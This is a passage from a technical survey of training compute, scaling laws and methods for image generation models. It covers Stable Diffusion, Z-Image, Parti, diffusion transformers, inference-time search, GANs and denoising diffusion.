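Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that the company had trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 A100s over the previous month. Running every chip for the whole month would come to nearly 3 million chip-hours, about 19 times the total that CompVis reported, so training presumably used only a small part of the cluster.

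Utilisation is the weakest number in both calculations. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else, and say they are unsure which rate is best. Some reported runs did worse:

- The developers of a language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) measured 5.5 × 10²² FLOP over about 235,000 A100 hours, which works out at 21%. At that rate Stable Diffusion's total would be 3.5 × 10²².
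- *BYOD* (2026) tested the 40% assumption on LLaDA, a language model that works by diffusion. Its 130,000 hours on H800s implied only 23.9%. At that rate Z-Image's total would be 2.7 × 10²³.

The ratio between the two image models is more reliable than either total. If both ran at the same utilisation, Z-Image used 6.7 times as many operations, because Alibaba used 2.1 times as many chip-hours on chips 3.2 times as fast. The cost hardly changed because the assumed rental price fell from about $4 an hour for an A100 to about $2 for an H800. Operations per dollar rose about 6.4-fold in a little over three years, faster than in Epoch AI's figures for buying chips. Neither rental price comes from an actual bill, and rental prices also depend on supply and demand.

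Alibaba spent 147,500 computing hours on training with small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, 142,500 on pictures of many sizes and on learning to edit, and 24,000 on final refinement. Small pictures take less computation, and according to *Z-Image* the model learned most of its basic visual knowledge from them, including how to write Chinese characters. These hours don't include the work of filtering and captioning the data.

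### Training compute of named models

In the next table, the figures up to Stable Diffusion 3 come from Epoch AI. They include ImageGPT, an autoregressive model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 V100-days. The Z-Image figure is the one given above. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that needed about 19.3% of Z-Image's compute. *Know, then Draw* (2026) gives about 6,600 H100 hours for its text-to-image model, which the table converts to compute at 40% utilisation.

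| Date | Model | Family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | BigGAN | GAN | no Epoch AI estimate |
| 2020 | ImageGPT | autoregressive | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | autoregressive | 4.7 × 10²² |
| May 2021 | ADM | diffusion | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| May 2022 | Imagen | diffusion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| June 2022 | Parti | autoregressive | 5.1 × 10²³ |
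| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1 | diffusion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| December 2022 | DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| June 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | diffusion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| November 2025 | Z-Image | diffusion | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| May 2026 | Lens | diffusion | 8.6 × 10²² |
| October 2026 | *Know, then Draw* model | autoregressive and diffusion | 9.4 × 10²¹ |
| Autumn 2026 | Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | – | undisclosed |
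| November 2026 | Images 2.6 (OpenAI) | – | undisclosed |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction on the estimates it calls confident, and tenfold or more on others. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), which describes an early text-to-image method, criticizes the DALL-E paper for not reporting enough detail to estimate the model's training requirements.

The series also lacks a good starting point in 2018 or 2019. Epoch AI lists StyleGAN at 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single V100 could do in just over two hours, even with 32-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. That is implausibly little for a leading model of the time, so there is no reliable figure for the total growth in compute since 2019.

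Training compute grew about 63-fold from ImageGPT to Parti, in roughly two years. Even if computing power per dollar grew 49% a year, cheaper chips would account for a factor of only 2.2. Most of the remaining factor of nearly 30 must have come from bigger budgets, since utilisation could hardly have changed that much. The two models came from different companies, but the result fits the wider trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable AI models of all kinds has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year between 2009 and 2022, though only about 1.6 a year for the largest systems since 2015.

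Published estimates of compute stop rising after Parti. Z-Image used slightly less compute than Parti, and the *Know, then Draw* model of October 2026 used about as much as ImageGPT. The companies behind the strongest commercial products may well have kept increasing their compute, but they haven't released figures.

Imagen and Parti are the hardest pair of models to reconcile with the view that compute explains image quality. Their COCO FIDs are practically equal, yet Parti used 34 times as much compute. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI's figure for Imagen evidently excludes T5-XXL, a language model that Google had already trained and that Imagen uses to process prompts. Epoch AI estimates T5-XXL's training compute at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice its entire figure for Imagen. With T5-XXL included, Imagen still used only about a tenth of Parti's compute.

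The compute used to train components borrowed from other models matters less for Stable Diffusion. Epoch AI estimates that CLIP's largest version, which is closely related to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, took 1.0 × 10²² FLOP to train. Including that would add about a fifth to Stable Diffusion's total.

### Who could run the models

By 2018, gaming cards were already fast enough for this work. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, released that year, had nearly the same 16-bit speed as a V100, and the RTX 4090, released a month after Stable Diffusion, was slightly faster than an A100. The main obstacle was memory, since the RTX 2080 Ti had only 11 gigabytes.

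Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on home graphics cards. CompVis advised users with less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory to load the model in 16-bit form, the same number format that had sped up training. Larger models released since then are harder to run at home. At 2 bytes per parameter, the image network of Qwen-Image needs about 40 gigabytes for its 20 billion parameters, and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 needs about 160 gigabytes for its 80 billion. Alibaba gave Z-Image only 6 billion parameters, which take up about 12 gigabytes, partly so that its fast version would run on consumer cards with less than 16 gigabytes of memory.

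Training a model like Stable Diffusion remained impractical for hobbyists. A single RTX 4090 working at an A100's pace would need about 17 years to complete the model's 150,000 hours of training, even if the training program fitted in its memory. Gaming cards let many more people use an open model without paying for a service, but they provided little of the compute used to train it.

### Image models fell behind language models

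In late 2019, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI lists the image classifier Noisy Student at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and the language model T5-11B at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Compute for the largest language models then grew faster. GPT-3, from May 2020, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 70 times as much as ViT-Huge, a leading vision model from October 2020. Epoch AI concludes that standalone vision models never caught up, and that the largest models instead began to handle text and images together.

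Epoch AI's vision series mostly covers models that recognise things in pictures, and it leaves out DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion. Including them narrows the gap with language models but doesn't close it. Parti used about a fifth as much compute as PaLM, a Google language model from the same spring. xAI's Grok 4, a language model from July 2025, used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, more than a thousand times the figure for the image generator Z-Image.

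Better chips alone can't explain why compute grew so much faster in one field than the other, because language and image developers could buy the same chips. Nor can they explain why pictures kept improving after 2022, when the published compute of image models stopped growing. DALL-E 2 now sits near the bottom of Artificial Analysis' ranking. Z-Image used only about 1.3 times as much compute, and its fast version ranked eighth there when the *Z-Image* paper came out. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict quality from compute, would have to be extraordinarily steep for such a small increase to explain that improvement.

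Computing power may still have helped indirectly. OpenAI built its 2025 image generator into GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 85 times Z-Image's total. OpenAI has not said how much of that went into images, and most of it probably went into language. But an image generator inside such a model can use what the model learned from text, so the computing power used to train language models may have improved images too.

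## What does more compute buy when the method stays the same?

Scaling experiments isolate the effect of compute better than a comparison of DALL-E 2 with a 2026 model, because the methods and data also changed between those two. In a scaling experiment, researchers train many versions of one design and vary only the size of the network and the amount of training. More compute reliably lowers the loss and the FID and makes pictures match their prompts more closely. In Google's Parti, a larger network also produced legible lettering. But the improvement is slow, and by one fitted formula, halving the FID takes about 19 times as much compute.

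Most of these formulas, or scaling laws, have the form

$$M(C) = A \cdot C^{-\alpha} + F$$

Here $M$ is the measure, such as the loss or FID, $C$ is the training compute, and researchers fit the numbers $A$, $\alpha$ and $F$ to their results. $F$ is the floor, the value that would remain with unlimited compute. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part above the floor by the same percentage. If $\alpha$ is 0.234, that percentage is 42%, so a score of 10 with a floor of 4 falls to about 7.5 after one tenfold increase and about 6 after two.

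### Autoregressive models

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted laws of this kind to small autoregressive image models in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained transformers on web photographs at several resolutions, and on video, mathematics problems and captioned images. The same type of formula fitted every kind of data, although each image resolution had its own exponent and loss floor. The loss on individual pictures fell with model size in the same way as the average loss.

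They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data. They found that the best amount of data grew only as the 0.4 power of model size. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so by this rule a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.2 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Later studies of diffusion models recommend much more data.

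One of their findings is a good reason not to judge a model by its loss alone. When they retrained the networks to classify ImageNet pictures, larger ones kept improving even at sizes where the loss for generating images was almost as low as it could go.

Parti provides the best evidence of how scale affects the pictures themselves. Yu and colleagues trained it at four sizes: 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. The FID on COCO fell from 10.71 at 750 million to 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. The last increase in size multiplied the parameters by almost seven but lowered the FID by only 11%.

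People noticed a bigger difference than that, preferring the 20-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one in 63% of comparisons for realism and 76% for match to the prompt. The largest model did especially well on prompts that called for text in the image or knowledge of the world. When asked for a kangaroo holding a sign with the words "Welcome Friends!", the smallest models drew scribbles on the sign, while the largest wrote the words. Imagen's developers got a related improvement by enlarging only the text encoder.

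### From U-Nets to transformers

Until late 2022, nearly all diffusion models used a U-Net. Its main operation is convolution, which slides small filters across the picture, so each layer mixes only neighbouring points. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) tested whether diffusion needed this design. They kept Stable Diffusion's compressor but replaced the U-Net with a transformer, and called the result a diffusion transformer, or DiT.

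The compressor turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 latent grid with four numbers at each position. The DiT cuts this grid into square patches and converts each patch into a token, which is a list of up to 1,152 numbers. Patches two positions wide give 256 tokens. The tokens pass through up to 28 similar blocks. In each block, attention lets each token draw on information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. A final layer converts the tokens into a prediction of the noise.

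The network also needs the category to draw and the noise level of its input. Peebles and Xie tried four ways of supplying this information. The best used it to rescale the numbers inside every block, and at the start of training each block passed its input through unchanged. After 400,000 training steps, this version's FID was nearly half that of one that added the information as two extra tokens, although both used practically the same compute.

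"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" compares 12 diffusion transformers (DiTs), combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. Halving the width of a patch quadruples the number of tokens, so one pass through the network takes at least four times as many operations, while the number of parameters hardly changes. Smaller patches still improved the FID, and models of different shapes had similar FIDs when a pass took a similar number of operations. Parameter counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how good a DiT will be. Larger models also made better use of training compute. Small models that trained for longer eventually did worse than large ones that trained for fewer steps.

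The largest diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2, clearly beat latent diffusion's U-Net on FID (lower is better) when both used guidance. Without guidance, the gap was small, with the transformer scoring 9.62 and the U-Net 10.56. The transformer also used more compute, about 119 billion operations per pass against 104 billion. These results are weak evidence that a transformer produces much better images than a U-Net using the same compute.

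Transformers had practical advantages, though. Peebles and Xie found that training was stable at every size, even though they copied most of their settings from an earlier U-Net and did not tune them. They also argued that image researchers could borrow training recipes from other fields that used transformers. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both adopted the design in 2024. But the U-Net's basic shape was still useful. *U-DiTs* (2024) describes transformers that shrink and then enlarge their input as a U-Net does. After the same number of training steps, these models beat plain DiTs while using fewer operations per pass.

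### A law for text-to-image diffusion

The DiT models generated images from ImageNet category labels. Liang, He and colleagues fitted scaling laws for models that generate images from text in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024). They trained transformers of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on 108 million images with machine-written captions, using six compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

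At each budget they tried several network sizes. A network that is too large gets through too little data before the budget runs out, and one that is too small can't learn enough from the data it sees. The loss plotted against size therefore forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the compute-optimal size. The low points at different budgets gave these formulas:

$$N = 0.0009 \cdot C^{0.568} \qquad D = 186.9 \cdot C^{0.432}$$

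$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The loss and the FID of the best models followed

$$L = 2.39 \cdot C^{-0.027} \qquad \text{FID} = 2.26 \times 10^{6} \cdot C^{-0.234}$$

To test the formulas, they trained a model of 958 million parameters with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 250 times the largest budget used to fit them. Its loss and FID were both close to the predictions. The laws also held for COCO's photographs, which were not in the training data, although the scores were worse. More compute also improved GenEval scores and the ratings from two models that predict human preferences.

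In these formulas, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 6% but the FID by 42%. Part of a diffusion model's loss is unavoidable because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy input, so a small change in the loss can accompany a visible change in the pictures. The FID here uses CLIP's features instead of Inception's, so its values can't be compared with those in the earlier tables.

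Under these laws, the gains from extra compute are probably far too small to explain the progress from DALL-E 2 to Z-Image. If the FID formula held at that scale, which is far beyond anything Liang and colleagues tested, Z-Image's extra compute would lower the FID by about 6%.

The exponents also depend on the model's design. Liang and colleagues compared a basic transformer, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence, with one that reads the text through separate attention layers. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by 6% in the basic transformer and 8.5% in the other. But Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 do well with text and image tokens in one sequence, so a small test like this can't show which design is best for a large model.

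Developers use such laws to plan training runs. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's report on a video generator, describes a similar study of seven image models with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. The team used the fitted curves to calculate the best model size and amount of data for a given compute budget.

### Abra

In August 2026, Chickering, Lin and colleagues at Luma AI published *ABRA*, a study with larger compute budgets and tighter controls. They trained six transformers of 60 million to 2 billion parameters, with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The models generated 512-by-512-pixel images and learned from about 100 million web images with a mix of web and machine-written captions.

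The researchers mainly wanted to know how much data to train a network of a given size on. They trained each model on 400 image tokens per parameter, which they expected to be well past the best amount. They kept the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, constant so they could treat a model's state partway through as the result of a shorter run. Six long runs could therefore replace hundreds of separate ones.

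The loss for a given amount of compute was lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter. The usual rule for language models, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is 20 tokens per parameter. Most ways of fitting the data put the optimum between 183 and 202, but allowing for measurement noise widens the range to about 180 to 270. The researchers excluded the 60-million-parameter model from the main estimate as an outlier.

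Parti, though autoregressive, was close to this ratio four years earlier. Its training run works out at about 190 image tokens per parameter.

### A budget for a 2-billion-parameter model

The rule makes it easy to plan a training run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters needs

$$2 \times 10^{9} \times 200 = 4 \times 10^{11}$$

image tokens, or 400 billion. Abra's compressor and a further regrouping step turn a 512-by-512 picture into a grid of 32 by 32, which makes 1,024 tokens. The model therefore has to see about 390 million pictures. With a collection of 100 million, it would see each one about four times.

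The compute follows from the approximation $C = 6ND$. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, for a total of six operations:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) = 4.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a tenth of what Stable Diffusion 1 used. It would take about 3,400 H800 hours and cost less than $7,000 at the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier for Z-Image.

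The 6ND rule somewhat underestimates training compute, probably because it leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. According to Abra's own fitted formula, a model of this size is optimal at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 50% more than the rule gives.

### Training past the optimum

A developer may prefer a smaller network than the compute-optimal one, trained for longer, because it costs less each time someone uses it. Chickering and colleagues found that using twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter, with total compute unchanged, raised the loss by less than 0.5%. In one set of language models they compared, the same choice raised the largest model's loss by about 4%. Too little data was far more harmful, so they advise developers who are unsure to choose a smaller model and more data.

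They call this overtraining nearly free, which is a little generous because the loss falls so slowly as compute increases. By their fitted curve, lowering the loss by 0.5% takes about 40% more compute, so a penalty just under 0.5% would be substantial. It may still be worth accepting for a model that millions of people use.

Z-Image appears to be smaller than optimal for its training compute. Abra's formula gives an optimal size of about 15 billion parameters, but Alibaba chose 6 billion. The estimate is rough because Z-Image's training compute is about 45 times the largest amount that Abra covers.

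The floor of the loss is the least certain part of the fit. It is 0.387 with the 60-million-parameter model included and 0.005 without it. The two curves nearly coincide over the range the experiments covered, and even at 10²⁵ FLOP they differ by only about 1.5%. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the loss will eventually level off well above zero.

Abra also gives developers a way to spot a training run that is going wrong. The researchers rescaled the loss curves of their three smallest models so that each started and finished at comparable points. After the first 15% of training, the curves differed from each other no more than repeated runs of one model did. A run that leaves this common curve has probably strayed from the optimum, though nobody has tested this on image models as large as commercial ones.

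### Different measures, different optima

The figure of 200 minimises the loss, but Chickering and colleagues found optima from 121 to 294 for measures of the finished pictures. Like FID, the KID, CMMD, KDD and DMMD scores in the table measure the distance between a collection of generated pictures and a collection of real ones, but they use other formulas or other networks.

| Measure | Network that supplies the features | Best image tokens per parameter |
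|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 |
| FID | Inception-v3 | 182 |
| Loss | – | about 200 |
| KID | Inception-v3 | 257 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 |

The best balance between data and network size also changes as compute grows. It shifts towards more data when measured by FID and KID, and towards larger networks when measured by the other image metrics. A developer who tunes for FID will therefore build a different model from one who tunes for CLIPScore. The study did not test which model people would prefer.

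The best guidance strength generally fell as models became larger and were trained for longer, so comparing them at one fixed strength could rank them wrongly. The researchers searched for the best strength separately for each model and measure.

Resolution also changes the rule. In a smaller experiment with models of up to 500 million parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter rose from 165 for pictures 256 pixels wide to 247 for pictures 768 pixels wide. Because larger pictures contain many more tokens, these figures imply that a model of 500 million parameters needs about 320 million small pictures or about 54 million large ones. High-resolution training is therefore more likely to be limited by compute than by the supply of pictures.

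### Should the model grow faster than the data?

For a model of about a billion parameters, Liang and Abra nearly agree on the number of tokens per parameter. Liang's formulas give about 270, counting text and image tokens together. Abra's figure is 200 image tokens per parameter, or about 250 with text included, although Liang's images were smaller.

Liang's and Abra's formulas diverge at larger compute budgets. The best model size grows as the 0.568 power of compute in Liang's formula and as the 0.495 power in Abra's. With a budget a thousand times larger, a developer using Liang's formula would make the model 51 times as large and use 20 times as much data, while one using Abra's would make the model 31 times as large and use 33 times as much data. According to Chickering and colleagues, Liang's formula leads to undertrained models at the largest scales.

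*Chimera*, a July 2026 study from Adobe by Ge, Jiang and colleagues, supports Abra on this point and suggests why Liang got a different answer. The study used 36 training runs on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and the analysis counts only those active ones. Three ways of estimating the exponent for model size gave 0.481, 0.505 and 0.516, which are close to an even split between model size and data.

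The disagreement probably comes from the learning rate. In an ordinary transformer, the best rate changes with the network's size. Ge and colleagues tuned the rate on a small network and then rescaled it for each part of the larger ones. When they repeated the study with a single unscaled rate for every size, the exponent rose to between 0.58 and 0.59. Liang and colleagues had also used one rate throughout, and their exponent is close to this biased result. Nobody has rerun Liang's experiment with rescaled rates, so this explanation is unproven.

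A badly chosen learning rate also wastes a lot of compute. For a model with 2 billion active parameters, the rescaling method cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2.4, from 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Abra used a related method, μP, to transfer its settings from small networks to large ones. In *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had adapted μP to diffusion transformers because tuning large models directly took so much compute that it limited how far developers could scale them.

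Chimera also has a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

$$L = 0.126 + \frac{5.28}{N^{0.315}} + \frac{33.8}{D^{0.336}}$$

The middle term is the penalty for limited network size, and the last is the penalty for limited data. With 2 billion active parameters and 400 billion tokens, slightly beyond the range of the fit, the penalties are about 0.006 and 0.004. Even an infinitely large network with infinite data would lower the loss from there by only about 8%. In this formula, enlarging only the network or only the dataset eventually stops helping because the other penalty doesn't shrink.

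Using these results, Ge and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token. It scored 0.82 on GenEval, the same as Z-Image's fast version, with about a twentieth of the chip time. The scaling laws describe only what happens within one design, so a gain of that size comes from a changed method and other differences between the projects.

### More steps for each picture

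A developer can also use more compute when a trained model generates an image. The simplest way is to remove the noise in more, smaller steps, but this soon stops helping. In Peebles and Xie's tests, extra steps did not make up for a smaller network. Their second-largest network, run for 1,000 steps, used five times as much compute per image as their largest, run for 128, and still had a worse FID (25.9 against 23.7).

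Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the gains from adding denoising steps usually flatten after a few dozen. They looked instead at using the extra compute to search for better random noise from which to start generation. Some starting noise leads to better pictures than others, and if the program adds no more noise along the way, the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

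Ma and colleagues' simplest method, random search, draws many starting points, makes a picture from each, and keeps the picture that a separate scoring model rates highest. Parti's developers had done something similar with 16 pictures per prompt. Ma and colleagues also tried making small changes to a promising starting point, and branching into several versions partway through the process.

The tests used FLUX.1 [dev] and 200 prompts. An ordinary picture took 30 passes through the network, and the search took another 2,880, enough to make 96 candidates. The table gives the results for random search. The last column is a grade out of 100 from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used to choose the pictures.

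| Scoring model that chose the picture | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

The aesthetic scorer ignores the prompt, so selecting by it made pictures more attractive but slightly less faithful. Selecting by CLIPScore had the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues call this problem verifier hacking. The more candidates a program tries, the more likely it is to find one that gets a high score despite flaws the scorer can't detect. ImageReward, a model trained on people's ratings and rankings of pictures, avoided most of the problem, and combining the three scorers worked best. But almost 100 times the compute raised the grade Gemini gave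 the pictures by only 3.9 points.

The gains were clearer on prompts with specific requirements. With 64 candidates and ImageReward as the scorer, FLUX.1's score for positioning objects rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and its score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The network did not change, so the search only found good pictures that the network could already make. Some of the improvement came from the scoring model, which someone else had trained.

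Search can let a smaller model compete with a larger one. With search, PixArt-Σ, a smaller diffusion transformer, matched or beat FLUX.1 on all four measures while using about 9% of the compute FLUX.1 needed for a single ordinary picture. Ma and colleagues describe their compute figures as approximate, and no people judged the results. But in their ImageNet tests, the smallest network was so much worse to begin with that search could not make up the difference, which fits what Peebles and Xie found for extra steps.

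Later work has looked for ways to search with less compute. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) reports that such methods need more careful tuning than methods that improve the model through training. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes a shortcut used by ICEdit, an earlier image-editing system. ICEdit runs a few steps from each starting point to make a preview, and a model that understands both images and text picks the one to finish. With too few steps, the preview is often too noisy to judge, but each added step uses more compute on candidates that will be rejected.

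## Why did diffusion replace GANs, and how much did the change of method add?

In 2021 diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet, and by the end of 2022 most leading text-to-image systems used diffusion. Diffusion models were easier to train and produced more varied pictures. In an early comparison at similar training compute, a diffusion model's FID was 29% lower than that of the best-known GAN. Much of that advantage came from guidance, without which diffusion still trailed the GAN. Researchers have not established whether diffusion also benefits more than GANs from extra compute.

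### The GAN objective

A GAN's generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. The second network, the discriminator $D$, takes a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined training as a contest over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real pictures $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. The total is high when the discriminator gives real pictures a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it.

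For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the picture in the real collection and in the generator's output. If a picture is three times as likely among the real ones, the best answer is 3/4. When the two collections match exactly, the answer is 1/2 for every picture and the generator has nothing left to improve.

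Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator is optimal at every step and each update directly changes the distribution of generated pictures. Real training changes a network's parameters instead. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof depends on convexity, the bowl shape that gives a problem a single lowest point, so it does not apply to neural networks.

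The original formula also gives the generator little to learn from at first, when its pictures look nothing like photographs. If the discriminator gives a generated picture a 0.01 probability of being real, a small change in its raw score, the number it converts into a probability, changes $\log(1-D)$ by only 0.01 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, which changes by 0.99 times as much. This makes the signal 99 times as strong without changing the solution of the contest.

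Loss of variety is harder to fix. The generator's part of the formula covers only the pictures it makes, so it contains no direct penalty for never drawing a cat. If one picture of a dog fools the current discriminator, the generator can lower its loss by turning many random inputs into that picture. Researchers now call this mode collapse. The discriminator can learn to reject the dog, but the generator may then switch to another picture.

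### BigGAN and the limits of scale

BigGAN was the best GAN on ImageNet before diffusion, and scale accounted for most of its improvement. Brock and colleagues began with an existing GAN whose FID was 18.65 at 128 by 128 pixels. Using eight times as many images in each training step lowered it to 12.39, and making the networks 50% wider lowered it to 9.54. Three changes to the design and training brought it to 8.51. About nine-tenths of the fall came from scale, although the order of the changes may have affected that share. A later version, BigGAN-deep, had four times as many layers but fewer parameters, and lowered the FID to 5.7.

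The larger models learned faster but collapsed sooner. In a collapse, picture quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. With up to 1,024 images per step, the original network trained for a million steps without collapsing. With 2,048, it collapsed after about 732,000 steps, and the wider network collapsed after about 295,000.

Brock and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output changes when a picture changes slightly. At the usual strength, the penalty made training stable but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that prevented a sudden collapse lowered the score by 20%. They got better results by letting the model collapse and using a copy saved just before.

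BigGAN's developers also found that its discriminator was memorising its training set. It correctly classified more than 98% of the training images but only 50–55% of ImageNet photographs outside that set, about the same as guessing. More data might therefore help, and one experiment supports this. When they trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a Google collection, it remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Doubling the width of the networks also lowered the FID on JFT-300M from 23.48 to 13.75, though it had not helped on ImageNet.

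BigGAN had another advantage over early diffusion models, called the truncation trick. Drawing the generator's random inputs from a narrower range makes individual pictures better but more alike. The Inception Score rewards pictures that an image classifier recognises with confidence, and a model can score highly even if it produces nearly the same picture every time for each class. At 128 pixels, BigGAN-deep's Inception Score was 124.5 without truncation and 253 at the truncation setting that gave the highest score. At that setting, its FID, which penalises such repetition, worsened from 5.7 to 25 (lower is better).

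### Learning to predict noise

A diffusion model trains without an opposing network, on one fixed task for which the correct answer is always available. Researchers had described the idea in 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel were the first to generate high-quality pictures with it, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

Training begins by mixing a real picture with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

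Here $x_0$ is the picture, with pixel values scaled between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture is left at noise level $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. With their settings, the picture and the noise have nearly equal weights at level 250 (0.72 and 0.69). At level 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at level 1,000 the picture's weight is 0.006. The formula produces any level in one calculation, so the program doesn't have to add the noise gradually.

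The network receives the noisy picture and its noise level, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.5 and the program draws a noise value of 1 for it. At level 500 the network receives $0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 1 = 1.10$, and the correct answer is 1. If the network predicts 0.9, this pixel's error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The network can use the surrounding pixels to tell how much of the 1.10 is noise.

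This loss also helps keep the generated pictures varied. Every training picture contributes to it, so a network that handled only a few kinds of dog would have large errors on everything else.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at level 1,000 and repeats one step until it reaches level 0:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise, and $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ sets how much of it to remove. $\alpha_t$ describes a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$. At each step the program subtracts a little of the predicted noise (about 1% at level 500), rescales the result and adds a small amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. Removing all the noise at once would give a blurry picture, because many different photographs could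 have produced the same noisy input and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average over them. Small steps let the program settle on one picture gradually.

The form of the loss mattered a great deal. The loss derived from probability theory gives each noise level its own weight. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, which put less emphasis on pictures that are almost clean and more on the harder, noisier ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide, the FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17. This 77% reduction is an unusually clear example of algorithmic progress because it did not require a larger network.

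On CIFAR-10, that score was about as good as a leading GAN's. On ImageNet, which was harder, an improved diffusion model scored 12.26 at 256 by 256 pixels in early 2021, while BigGAN-deep scored 6.95 (lower is better).

### The model that beat BigGAN

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI suspected that this gap existed because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs and because GANs could give up variety to gain fidelity. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

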